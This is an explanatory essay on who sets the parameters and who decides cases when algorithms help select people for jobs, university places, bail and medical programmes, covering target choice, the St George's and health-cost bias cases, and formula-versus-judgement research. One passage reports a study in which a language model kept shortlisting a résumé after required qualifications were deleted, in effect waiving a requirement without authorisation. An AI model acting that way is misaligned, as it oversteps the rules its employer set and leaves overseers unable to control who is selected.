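# Who sets the rules and who decides when algorithms help select people

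## The steps of a selection decision and who can hold each one

A selection decision is the choice of some people from a pool, for a benefit or a burden. Employers select applicants for jobs, universities select students, judges select which defendants to release before trial, welfare agencies select claimants to investigate, and hospitals select patients for a scarce treatment. Formal selection procedures are old; imperial China began examining candidates for its civil service in 605. Today an algorithm often does part of the work. Here, an algorithm is any procedure, usually a computer program, that turns information about a person into a score, which can be a number or a rank. The procedure may just add three marks together. It may also be a statistical model that a data scientist has fitted to the records of past employees, or a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots)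 that takes in a résumé and returns a number out of 100.

A selection involves at least eight separate pieces of work, often done by people in different organisations and sometimes years before the applicant applies. In public debate about these systems, people tend to ask whether a person or a machine decides, which is hard to answer in that form because the work is divided in this way.

An invented example makes this easier to see. An employer has 1,000 applicants, 100 interview places and 20 posts. (The employer does not exist, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.) Three inputs go into a first-stage score: a work-sample test, in which applicants do a short piece of the actual job; an application form, which someone rates against a fixed scale; and relevant experience. The employer puts each input on a scale from 1 to 5, multiplies it by a weight, which is how much that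 input counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight × test) + (weight × form) + (weight × experience)

The 100 applicants with the highest scores get an interview. Managers then meet those 100 and hire 20 of them.

### The eight steps

In the table, a vendor is a company that sells or rents out the software, and a reviewer is the person who sees the algorithm's output and decides or approves the case.

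| Step | In the invented example | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the goal | Fill 20 posts with people who will do the work well | Legislator (in courts and public services), management |
| 2. Choose the target | Pick something measurable, such as a supervisor's rating after a year | Management, data scientist, vendor |
| 3. Gather the evidence | Choose the three inputs, run the test, rate the forms, record experience | Management for the choice of inputs; reviewers, vendor or algorithm for the collecting and rating |
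| 4. Set the weights | Decide how much the test counts against the form and experience | Management, data scientist, vendor, or an algorithm that fits weights to past outcomes |
| 5. Set the cutoff | Draw the line between an interview and a rejection | Legislator, management, vendor, or the algorithm by default |
| 6. Decide the case | Invite or reject this applicant | Reviewer, algorithm, or the two together |
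| 7. Hear exceptions and appeals | Deal with the applicant whose test crashed halfway | Senior management, a second reviewer, a court or tribunal |
| 8. Check results | Find out how the people hired turned out, and who lost out | Management, data scientist, outside auditor |

Step 2 is to choose the target, a measurable outcome that stands for a goal such as "people who will do the work well", because a model can't predict the goal directly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) uses Barocas and Selbst's term "target variable" and warns that discrimination can enter a system through the way an organisation defines it. The available data can lead an organisation to choose a target far from its goal. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe a recommender system at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Jobindex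 recruiters contact people who might suit a vacancy, but the company never learns whether the employer hires them. It does learn whether those people liked the suggestion, so it trained the recommender on that feedback. A candidate's interest in a job is reasonable to predict, but it is different from being good at the job.

The same steps appear in bail. A legislature sets the goal, and the target is typically a failure to appear in court or an arrest before trial. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) used these two outcomes. Someone fixes the inputs, the weights and the score that counts as high risk. A judge decides each case, a higher court hears appeals, and an agency can check who came back to court. In university admission, the institution states what kind of class it wants, picks a target such as first-year grades, chooses and weights the evidence, and sets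 a cutoff. Readers decide on each file and may see a model's score beside it, as in the field experiment in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). The institution hears appeals and can follow the admitted students' results.

### Setting the parameters and deciding a case

Someone has to settle the goal, the target, the weights and the cutoff before anyone opens an application. Those choices, together with the list of inputs and the rules on exceptions, are the parameters of the selection. A case decision is a decision about one person. Gathering evidence and hearing exceptions involve both. The choice to use a work-sample test and the rule that allows a resit after a technical fault are parameters, while marking one applicant's test and granting one applicant a resit are case decisions. The cutoff is a parameter even though the invented employer fixes only the number of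 places and nobody knows the hundredth-highest score until all the scores are in, because the employer has already fixed the rule that produces it.

A parameter affects the outcome for everyone in the pool, including people whom nobody ever looks at, whereas a reviewer's decision affects the outcome for one person. Suppose that one applicant in the example has 5 on the test, 2 on the form and 3 for experience, and another has 3, 4 and 4. With equal weights, the second is ahead by 11 to 10. If the employer doubles the weight of the test, the first is ahead by 15 to 14. If these two are competing for the last interview place, whoever set the weights has determined which of them gets it, without knowing about either applicant. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with five hypothetical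 candidates for a management post. Doubling the weight of an ability test and an interview leaves the top two in place and swaps the third and fourth.

An organisation can hand over the casework and keep control of the parameters, provided that whoever does the casework does not change them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) base a résumé-screening design on this distinction. A recruiter who recognises that an unusual career meets a job requirement is interpreting evidence, but letting someone through who does not meet it changes the rule, and in their design only a designated administrator may authorise that. They also want the record to show which of the two happened, because being shortlisted through a waiver is no evidence that an applicant has the qualification.

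An employer can easily leave the cutoff to a model by accident. Roy and colleagues gave four large language models 210 artificial résumés for 14 jobs, and asked sometimes for a score from 0 to 100 and sometimes for "shortlist" or "reject". The employer still has to set a cutoff when the model returns a score, but a yes or no already has the model's own cutoff built in. To estimate that cutoff, Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best reproduced each model's yes/no answers, and got values from 53 for one model to 73 for two others. An employer who asks for a yes or no has therefore not set a cutoff and would struggle to say what it is. The differences don't establish that some models are stricter, since the models may simply use the scale differently, and for two of them the match was loose, at about 80% balanced accuracy. More worryingly, when the researchers deleted three required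 qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score from one model, MiniMax-M3, fell from 72.0 to 59.5, yet its yes/no answer stayed at "shortlist" in every run. In effect, the system waived a requirement in the job description without anyone having authorised it.

### Mechanical combination and holistic judgement

Once the evidence is collected, the next step is to combine it into a single verdict. Mechanical combination applies the same fixed rule to everyone, while in holistic judgement a person or committee weighs the evidence mentally, without a fixed rule. Psychologists have contrasted the two for decades, often calling them "statistical" and "clinical". Grove and Meehl (1996) described the first as an equation, formula, graph or table and the second as an informal conclusion reached "in the head". A useful test from Neumann et al. (2021) is that mechanical combination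 gives each piece of information an explicit weight.

As Meijer and colleagues explain, the distinction between mechanical and holistic judgment concerns how the evidence is combined, not what kind of evidence it is. An interviewer's impression can go into a mechanical rule if the interviewer first records it as a number. A hiring manager who combines the evidence in their head has judged holistically, even if they give careful reasons for the choice. A mechanical rule also does not need a computer. Meijer and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, for which staff give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 on each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and add up the numbers.

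Large language models don't fit the scheme neatly. They are software, but a model that reads a whole résumé and returns one number applies no explicit weights. An employer also can't assume that it treats all candidates alike. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés at a time, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. In this scheme, such a score seems closer to another holistic opinion, which a mechanical rule could then use as an input.

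Holistic judgement also changes who holds each step. A reviewer who weighs the evidence afresh for each applicant sets the weights (step 4) while deciding the case (step 6), and usually sets the cutoff as well. Management may have a policy on how much experience should count, but nothing in the procedure makes the reviewer follow it. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, found that holistic combination predicted work and academic performance substantially less well than mechanical combination, though practitioners continued to prefer it.

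### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms common in aviation, defence and transport describe a person's role when an automated system acts. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in the decision on each case. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines this more strictly, so that the system cannot act without a human's approval. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without a person taking part in the decision or supervising it.

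Writers don't all define "in the loop" and "on the loop" the same way. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) reserves "in the loop" for constant, uninterrupted control, like a driver's control of a car, and counts the power to override as "on the loop". *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) classes automated credit decisions as on the loop as long as people can override them afterwards. Under this definition, a lender can claim human oversight of a refusal that nobody looked at until the customer complained.

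In the invented example, a recruiter who approves all 1,000 invitations and rejections is in the loop. If the software sends the letters while a recruiter monitors them and can stop any of them, the recruiter is on the loop. More likely, the recruiter reads the files of the top 100 and never opens the rest. A human is then in the loop for those 100 people but not for the other 900, unless someone goes back to look at their files. It is therefore worth asking which applicants a claim about human oversight covers.

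The amount of automation does not determine who has authority either. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, grades them on five levels, from software that extracts or rewrites text to software that can contact people on its own. It records authority over the employment decision separately, because software can conduct an interview while a person keeps the final say. Green and Chen reverse the phrase "human in the loop" to "algorithm in the loop", because most of these tools inform a person who then decides. They argue that researchers should therefore evaluate the person's decisions as well as the model's output.

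All of these terms describe step 6, though there have been attempts to broaden them. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) proposes extending the loop to requirements, design, deployment and governance as well as the moment of use. The motive is sound, since people exercise a great deal of control at those stages. But with a meaning that broad, a rejected applicant can no longer tell from the phrase whether anyone read the file. It seems better to keep the narrow meaning and say separately who holds each of the other steps.

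### What "a human makes the final decision" leaves open

The invented employer can truthfully say that managers make every hiring decision. But of the 980 applicants who don't get a job, only 80 met a manager. The other 900 were rejected at the cutoff. The managers do choose, but only among the 100 people whom the inputs, weights and cutoff selected. An employer that says "A human makes the final decision" has told us who holds step 6 for the applicants who get that far, but not who sets the target, the weights or the cutoff, or who would notice if the score was screening out the wrong people.

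Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, from September 2017 to September 2022, and describes the process as human-in-the-loop. Employers state what they need, and an agency analyst turns that into filters and keywords without recording which ones or why. A commercial platform, TalentClue, then searches and ranks the candidates using matching rules and weights that the vendor disclosed to neither the agency nor the auditor. The analyst reviews the resulting profiles and writes a shortlist, again with no formal protocol, and the employer interviews and hires. Nobody records who was left out of the search results, and the agency does not systematically collect outcomes for the people it shortlisted. People therefore decide on every candidate the search returns, but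 the vendor controls the weights, and step 8 has no regular holder. The data stop in 2022, and the agency may have changed its practice since.

Vendors have their own reasons to stress that a human makes the final decision. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, examined a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool questions candidates in a chat, scores each answer separately, and gives the recruiter a list ranked by weighted total. The vendor's position was that the tool scores candidates and the recruiter decides. Recruiters could see each candidate's answers and the score for each, but could not edit a score to move someone up or down the list. A recruiter with hundreds of candidates who disagrees with the ranking has to work around it by hand, which is far more work than accepting it.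 Some scores came from a model and others from outsourced human assessors, and the screen did not show which were which.

Brännström and colleagues then modelled three ways of fitting the tool into the municipality's high-volume hiring. In the first, it filters applicants as a pre-screen, and later steps don't use its score. In the second, recruiters see its scores alongside their own from video interviews, with no rule for reconciling the two, so whoever is looking decides how to weight them. In the third, it replaces the video interviews and produces the shortlist. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), by the same three authors, lists the points at which such a process drops people: hard requirements, the ranking threshold, a selection meeting and the manager's final choice. The third version removes the selection meeting, and the ranking threshold limits whom the remaining humans can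 choose. In all three versions, a manager still signs off on every hire.

The assessment took place before deployment, so it identifies where responsibility could be lost but doesn't measure how often that happens. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that was paid to do it, which is a reason for some caution about how useful it was. Still, the municipality seems to have taken the findings seriously. Three months later, it had added formal checkpoints and documentation routines to its hiring process to make clear who was responsible for what.

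## Choosing the goal and the outcome to predict

The invented employer wants people who will do the work well, which could mean working fast, making few mistakes, being easy to work with or still being there in three years. Even if the employer knew how all 1,000 applicants would turn out on each of these, it would still have to decide how much a fast but careless worker is worth compared with a slow and careful one. The employer can learn from data how often speed and carelessness go together, what mistakes cost and how accurately a model can predict each outcome, but not which outcome to care about.

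Accuracy can't settle which outcome to predict, because analysts measure it against an outcome that someone has already chosen. If one model predicts resignations very well and another predicts supervisors' ratings only moderately well, it doesn't follow that the employer should select on resignations.

Somebody has to choose which outcome a model predicts, although this step can look purely technical. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) explains why predictive models appeal to policymakers, who find it hard to write good rules for deciding about people. A model seems to make writing those rules unnecessary, because whatever best predicts the outcome becomes the policy, and that policy looks like a fact about the world instead of somebody's opinion.

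### Past decisions, later outcomes and ratings

Most targets come from one of three kinds of record. An organisation can train a model on its past decisions, such as whom it hired or admitted. It can use later outcomes, such as whether a person stayed a year or what grades a student got. Or it can use ratings from supervisors, customers or users.

Past decisions are convenient to predict because the employer has one on file for every previous applicant, including those it rejected, whereas it knows how long applicants stayed only if it hired them (the problem of selective labels). It also doesn't have to wait a year for the data. But the model can only learn what the selectors thought. Wang and colleagues say that such a model inherits every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency. They give the example of a sign of disease that a computer could detect in medical images but doctors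 miss. A model trained on the doctors' verdicts won't pick it up, because the doctors labelled those images healthy.

Later outcomes can show that the selectors were wrong. If an employer has always been wary of people without degrees, but the few it hired did well, the outcome data will contain some evidence of that. But outcomes also have causes other than the person. People leave because of a bad manager, and arrests depend partly on where the police patrol.

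A rating is also someone's opinion, though the rater has usually seen the work. The candidate feedback that Jobindex used is a rating too, but those candidates had seen only the suggested vacancy. A supervisor who prefers people like herself will pass that preference on to the model through her ratings. If the target is "rated well after a year", people who left after six months have no rating. The employer must either drop them from the data or count them as failures, and counting them as failures mixes staying into a target that was supposed to measure performance.

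In the invented example, suppose that three applicants are competing for the last interview place. Ana went to the same university as most of the managers. Ben has held one job for nine years and lives nearby. Chloe did best on the work-sample test but changes jobs often. Three models, one for each target, give these invented estimates:

| Applicant | "Was hired before": chance that past recruiters would have hired this person | "Stayed a year": chance of staying | "Rated well": chance of a good rating |
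|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | **70%** | 60% | 50% |
| Ben | 40% | **90%** | 45% |
| Chloe | 30% | 50% | **75%** |

Each target leads to a different person being selected, even if all three models are perfectly accurate. If the employer lets an algorithm fit the weights to past data, the target also determines how much the test counts relative to experience.

### St George's: copying the selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of them and made offers to roughly 70% of those, so it rejected most applicants on their forms alone. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the vice-dean, Geoffrey Franglen, studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote a program to imitate them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*,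 gives the aims as saving work and removing inconsistencies. By 1979 the program's results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening.

The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for having a non-European name, and that women lost three points on average. Lowry and Macpherson estimate that up to 60 of about 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

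The school had tested its program in 1979 by comparing it with the panel. The program did well because it copied the panel, including its prejudice, so even perfect agreement would not have exposed the problem. Comparing St George's with other schools wouldn't have exposed it either, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson point out that such percentages mean little without knowing the share of applicants with such names, which nobody was collecting.

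Some staff became suspicious, and an internal review found that the program was using name and place of birth. Franglen assured the staff that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers went to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. In February 1988 it found that the school had discriminated.

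The school offered places to three people it had previously rejected. In an answer recorded in Hansard, the record of the UK Parliament, a minister said the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The commission also recommended that the national application form ask about racial origin, and the government proposed talks with the admissions bodies about monitoring applicants.

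Removing the program would not have removed the prejudice, because the selectors were prejudiced before it was written. The Independent later reported on two surveys of medical school entry, one of them apparently the national study of 6,901 applicants that McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) published as *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*. Discrimination had fallen since 1986, but 12 of 28 schools were still significantly less likely to accept applicants with non-European surnames. According to IEEE Spectrum, St George's was caught only because its bias was written into a program. That may be a little strong, but a 15-point deduction is easier to prove than prejudice in a selector's judgement.

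### The health-care program: cost in place of need

An organisation that predicts a later outcome avoids copying its selectors, but the outcome can mislead it in another way. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied software that US health systems use to find patients for programmes of extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those between the 55th and 97th.

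The hospital wanted to help the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developer used health-care cost as a proxy for need. Both substitutions are plausible, as sick people tend to cost more. In its slides on the study, the US insurer SCAN Health Plan says the model predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients.

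Black patients have worse access to care, so less money is spent on them than on White patients who are equally ill. In the data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average (1.90 against 1.20), but their average cost was only 12% higher ($8,442 against $7,540). A model that predicts cost correctly will therefore rank Black patients too low for how ill they are. At the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

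A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of need too, since patients have to see a doctor to be diagnosed. If anything, the true gap should be larger than the measured one. The researchers also found more signs of uncontrolled illness in the laboratory results and vital signs of Black patients with the same score.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because cost was the wrong outcome to predict. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reported that Obermeyer's team was working with the developer to address the problem. Obermeyer told the magazine he hoped developers would run basic audits before using a product on real patients.

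### The argument against predicting individuals

Wang and colleagues think that choosing targets more carefully would not be enough to fix the problem. They use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome and then making a decision about that individual based on the prediction. Bail risk scores and models that predict applicants' first-year university grades both count. A program like the one at St George's doesn't, because it imitates past judgements. They picked eight consequential applications from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and they say that there is at least partial evidence for each of their seven objections to predictive optimization in all eight.

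Wang and colleagues illustrate the argument with a fictional US state that drops its minimum driving age and instead licenses people whom a model rates as unlikely to crash. Because accidents are rare, the developers train the model partly on speeding violations, which are a different outcome from crashes. The training data include nobody under 16, so the model works worse than expected on the new applicants. Some families move to wealthier neighbourhoods because a better address improves the score. A teenager who fails can appeal, but gets no explanation to challenge. Wang and colleagues add that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, with or without machine learning, and that technical changes don't fix a model that works worse for some groups.

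The remaining objection from Wang and colleagues is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Kleinberg and co-authors had argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, just as a forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the chance of rain. Wang and colleagues reply that they haven't come across a real policy problem like that. A judge who has a forecast that a defendant will miss court, for instance, still doesn't know whether detention would work better than a text message the day before. The objection looks very strong for bail and extra medical care. It seems weaker for hiring, because the employer mostly wants to know how a person will do if hired, and hiring is the action it is considering.

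In their 2023 draft, Wang and three colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate". In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say instead that it fails on its own terms. In their own summary of the work, they would still treat any use as illegitimate until the developer justifies it. All four are also on the provisional author list of a working paper by Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) on the difference between prediction and intervention.

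A manager who hires someone is also making a prediction, though without saying so, and much of the critique applies to her too. Her idea of a good employee may not match the employer's goal, her experience comes from people hired in earlier years, and she can't foresee an applicant's divorce any better than a model can. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that it doesn't require anyone to state a goal. Many employers don't check these predictions either. *Hiring, Algorithms, and Choice* (Bhargava and Assadi, 2023) cites a finding that only about a third of US companies monitor whether their hiring practices lead to good employees.

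So the critique doesn't show that a person should do the predicting instead. But an organisation can also use a plain rule, an option the reply leaves out. A driving test checks what someone can do now, and a person who fails it knows what to practise. Its designers presumably predicted that people who pass will drive safely, but an applicant only has to meet a standard and doesn't lose out because of what similar people did. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that well-designed formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks.

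Managers may also use interviews for something other than prediction. Bhargava and Assadi argue that interviews let people choose whom they will work with, and that this choice has a value of its own even if interviewers predict badly. If they are right, that is a reason to keep interviews, but not to trust them as measurements.

Wang and colleagues seem right to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model, but it would be odd to exempt those who prefer to keep the existing interviews.

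### Goals that no single target holds

Some goals concern the whole group selected. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes selective university admission as building a class that meets several competing goals, which an institution can't do by ranking applicants on one notion of merit.

The value of admitting an applicant depends on who else is coming, and a model that scores each file separately can't take that into account. Suppose a university has two places left and three applicants, two physicists with predicted first-year averages of 90 and 88, and a classicist with 80, who would be the only one in the class. Ranking by predicted average selects the two physicists. If the university wants a classicist, it should take one physicist and the classicist. It could instead add ten points to the classicist's score, but the next five classicists would then get the same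 ten points, even though the university needed only one.

The university in that study uses its model for a more limited purpose. The model estimates an applicant's chance of admission from historical admissions data, and officers see the result on a scale from 1 to 10. They can use the score to decide which files to read first or to catch a strong applicant they might have overlooked, but it doesn't determine who is admitted or rejected. The model still predicts past decisions, so the worry from St George's applies, and deleting an input isn't enough to fix it. Earlier work at the same university found that removing race data from ranking algorithms made the top-ranked pool less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

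An employer that wants two things from each person has an easier problem, because it can combine two targets. If the invented employer averages the chance of staying and the chance of a good rating, Ben beats Chloe by 67.5 to 62.5. If it gives the rating twice the weight, Chloe beats Ben by about 67 to 60. It could also set a minimum chance of staying and rank the people who meet it by their chance of a good rating. Each method requires someone to decide how much of one aim to give up for the other, and a data scientist has no special authority to make that decision.

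### What to settle in writing before building a model

An organisation should answer the questions below before anyone fits a model, while nobody yet knows which applicants the answers will favour. Legislators or senior management should answer the questions about aims, because they have to defend the result. Data scientists should say what the records can support, but they shouldn't end up choosing the target by picking the most complete column in the database.

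| Question | Who should answer |
|---|---|
| What is the selection for, and whom should it benefit? | Legislature, board or senior management |
| Which outcome will stand for that goal, and what does it leave out? | Senior management, with people who know the work |
| Why predict at all, instead of setting a standard that applicants can see and try to meet? | Whoever proposes the model |
| What affects the recorded outcome besides the person, such as spending, policing or a manager's taste? | Data scientist, with the staff who create the records |
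| Whose outcomes are missing? | Data scientist |
| Which people would lose their place under another reasonable target? | Data scientist runs the comparison; senior management decides |
| What will the organisation do with a prediction, and would some other action serve the goal better? | Senior management, with the staff who handle cases |
| Which aims does the target not cover, and who will look after them? | Senior management or an admissions committee |

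More than one person should sign the answers. At St George's, Franglen wrote the program and then vouched for it when colleagues raised doubts, and many staff did not know what it contained. The commission later recommended that no one person be solely responsible for any stage, and that everyone who takes part in a selection find out what the program does.

Comparing targets often takes little work. The hospital in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues held both costs and diagnoses for the same patients, so an analyst could have ranked the patients by each measure before the first enrolment and checked which patients' ranks changed.

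## Who should gather the evidence and who should combine it

Suppose the invented employer has chosen its target, a supervisor's rating after a year. It must now collect evidence on 1,000 people and turn each person's evidence into a single verdict. These are different tasks, which is easy to overlook because a manager who interviews someone and then says "hire her" has done both. People are often good at collecting evidence, and only a person can collect some of it. For almost a century, researchers have compared how well people and simple formulas combine evidence, and the formulas have usually done as well or better.

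### Separating the two tasks

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace these comparisons back to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. He counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as age, offence and previous record, were favourable or unfavourable according to experts. Three prison psychiatrists who made their own predictions were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

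In 1943 Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that had two inputs, an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors had the same information, plus more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's first-year grades about as well as the equation did, and men's less well. By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such studies. Meehl counted one study in the people's favour, but if a statistical error in it is corrected, the formula did at least as well as the people in all of them.

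Many of these studies mixed up two questions, which Sawyer separated in *Measurement and prediction, clinical and statistical* (1966). One is whether the evidence comes from someone's judgement or from a test or record. The other is whether a person or a fixed rule then combines it. All four combinations are possible:

| | A person combines it | A fixed rule combines it |
|---|---|---|
| **A person's judgement supplies the evidence** | A manager interviews an applicant and decides | Interviewers rate an applicant on set scales, and a formula adds up the ratings |
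| **A test or record supplies the evidence** | A counsellor reads test scores and predicts grades | An equation turns test scores and school marks into a predicted grade |

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study by Einhorn (1972) in which pathologists examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was fatal at the time. They rated each slide on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine separate ratings predicted survival modestly well. So the pathologists had seen useful evidence in the slides but failed to combine it well themselves.

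But not all the evidence a person gathers is worth having. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement* (Kreiter, O'Shea and colleagues, 2018) reviews the evidence on medical school admissions. It puts the reliability of a traditional interview, roughly how far a repeat interview would give the same result, at about 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. After statistical correction, interview scores had a correlation of about 0.29 with later outcomes, where 0 means the score doesn't help predict the outcome and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. An interview therefore provides some information, but an organisation should want more than one interviewer's opinion. Meijer and colleagues recommend using structured interviews and averaging the ratings when several interviewers score the same candidate.

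### How much accuracy holistic judgement loses

The broadest comparison of people's predictions with those of formulas is *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), which pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Doctors, parole boards, admissions committees and others predicted things such as diagnoses, violence and success in training. They had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove and colleagues excluded comparisons in which people could decline to predict the hard cases but the formula had to predict every case.

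Mechanical combination was about 10% more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's version of the count, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the people were more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in 64. A study counted for one side only if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. The eight exceptions had no type of prediction or profession in common, so they don't point to a field where people reliably do better. Experience and professional training made almost no difference.

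In nearly half the studies, formulas and human judgment did about equally well. Advocates of formulas tend to count these results as support because a formula costs less, but that is true only where somebody has already put the evidence into a usable form.

For jobs and university places, the most direct evidence is still the 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues. They found 17 studies, with 25 separate samples, in which a formula and a person or panel both predicted the same outcome for workers or students. The formula never had information that the people lacked, except possibly in one case where the records don't make clear what the assessors had seen. In many of the studies the assessors knew the job and the organisation well. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome.

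| Outcome | Samples | Holistic judgement | Formula | Formula, strictest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grade point average | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes, such as finishing a degree | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

There are two columns for the formula because weights fitted to one group of employees partly reflect chance features of that group, and so work less well on the next. The strictest estimate is for an employer that fits the weights once and then uses them on new applicants, and the other is for one that keeps refining them as data come in. Kuncel and colleagues' headline figure, an improvement of more than 50% in predicting job performance, comes from comparing 0.44 with 0.28. On the strictest estimate, the improvement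 is about 43%, and the formula has no advantage for advancement or the other academic outcomes.

Still, the formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples before any correction for overfitting. The exception was a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings did better. Kuncel and colleagues also calculate that an employer that hires 30% of applicants can lose about a quarter of the gain in good hires from its selection procedure by combining the evidence holistically.

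### Why people lose accuracy: the lens model

Psychologists explain the gap with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. The idea is that a manager can't see next year's performance directly and has to look at it through the inputs, as if through a lens. An analyst can describe her judgements as a weighted sum of the inputs, and can describe the actual outcomes as another weighted sum of the same inputs. Her accuracy then depends on four quantities, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, define as follows:

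- Predictability (Rₑ) is the correlation between the outcome and the best possible weighted sum of the inputs.
- Match (G) is the correlation between that best weighted sum and the weighted sum that describes the manager. It is high if her usual weights are close to the right ones.
- Consistency (Rₛ) is the correlation between her actual judgements and the weighted sum that describes them. It is high if she treats every applicant's evidence in the same way.
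- Unmodelled knowledge (C) is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she tends to depart from her usual weights in the right direction.

Her accuracy, meaning the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes, is:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²) × (1 − Rₛ²))

Suppose predictability is 0.6, match is 0.8, consistency is 0.7 and the manager has no unmodelled knowledge, so C is 0. The second term of the equation is then 0, and her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34. If an analyst works out her average weights from her past judgements and builds a formula that applies them to everyone, the formula is perfectly consistent, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. The best formula also has the right weights, so its accuracy is 0.60.

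A statistical copy of a manager can judge applicants better than she does, even though it contains only what she put there, because it applies her usual weighting consistently. She might usually count the test twice as much as the application form, but give more weight to a form she likes and barely read another at the end of a long afternoon. If these variations have nothing to do with how the applicants will perform, they only add noise to her judgements. The copy keeps her two-to-one weighting and removes the noise. In *Man versus model of man*, Goldberg (1970) proposed using such copies to improve professional judgements. An organisation doesn't need any outcome data to build one, only a record of what its experts decided.

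The manager could still beat her copy if her departures from it contained enough insight. With the numbers above, C would have to exceed about 0.25, or about 0.46 for her to beat the best formula. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.05 across 259 task settings from 78 papers (249 settings in the published version, *Determinants of linear judgment*, 2008). Average accuracy was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their copies.

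Those averages need care because most of the settings were laboratory tasks, and Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the accuracy of the copies from the equation instead of testing them on new cases. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, add that earlier reviews had not properly corrected for problems such as measurement error. This could distort estimates of how much results vary between studies, and therefore conclusions about which conditions favour a copy.

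A copy also reproduces any faults in the weights, as the program at St George's reproduced its selectors' prejudice. In the equation, copying raises consistency to 1 but does not change match.

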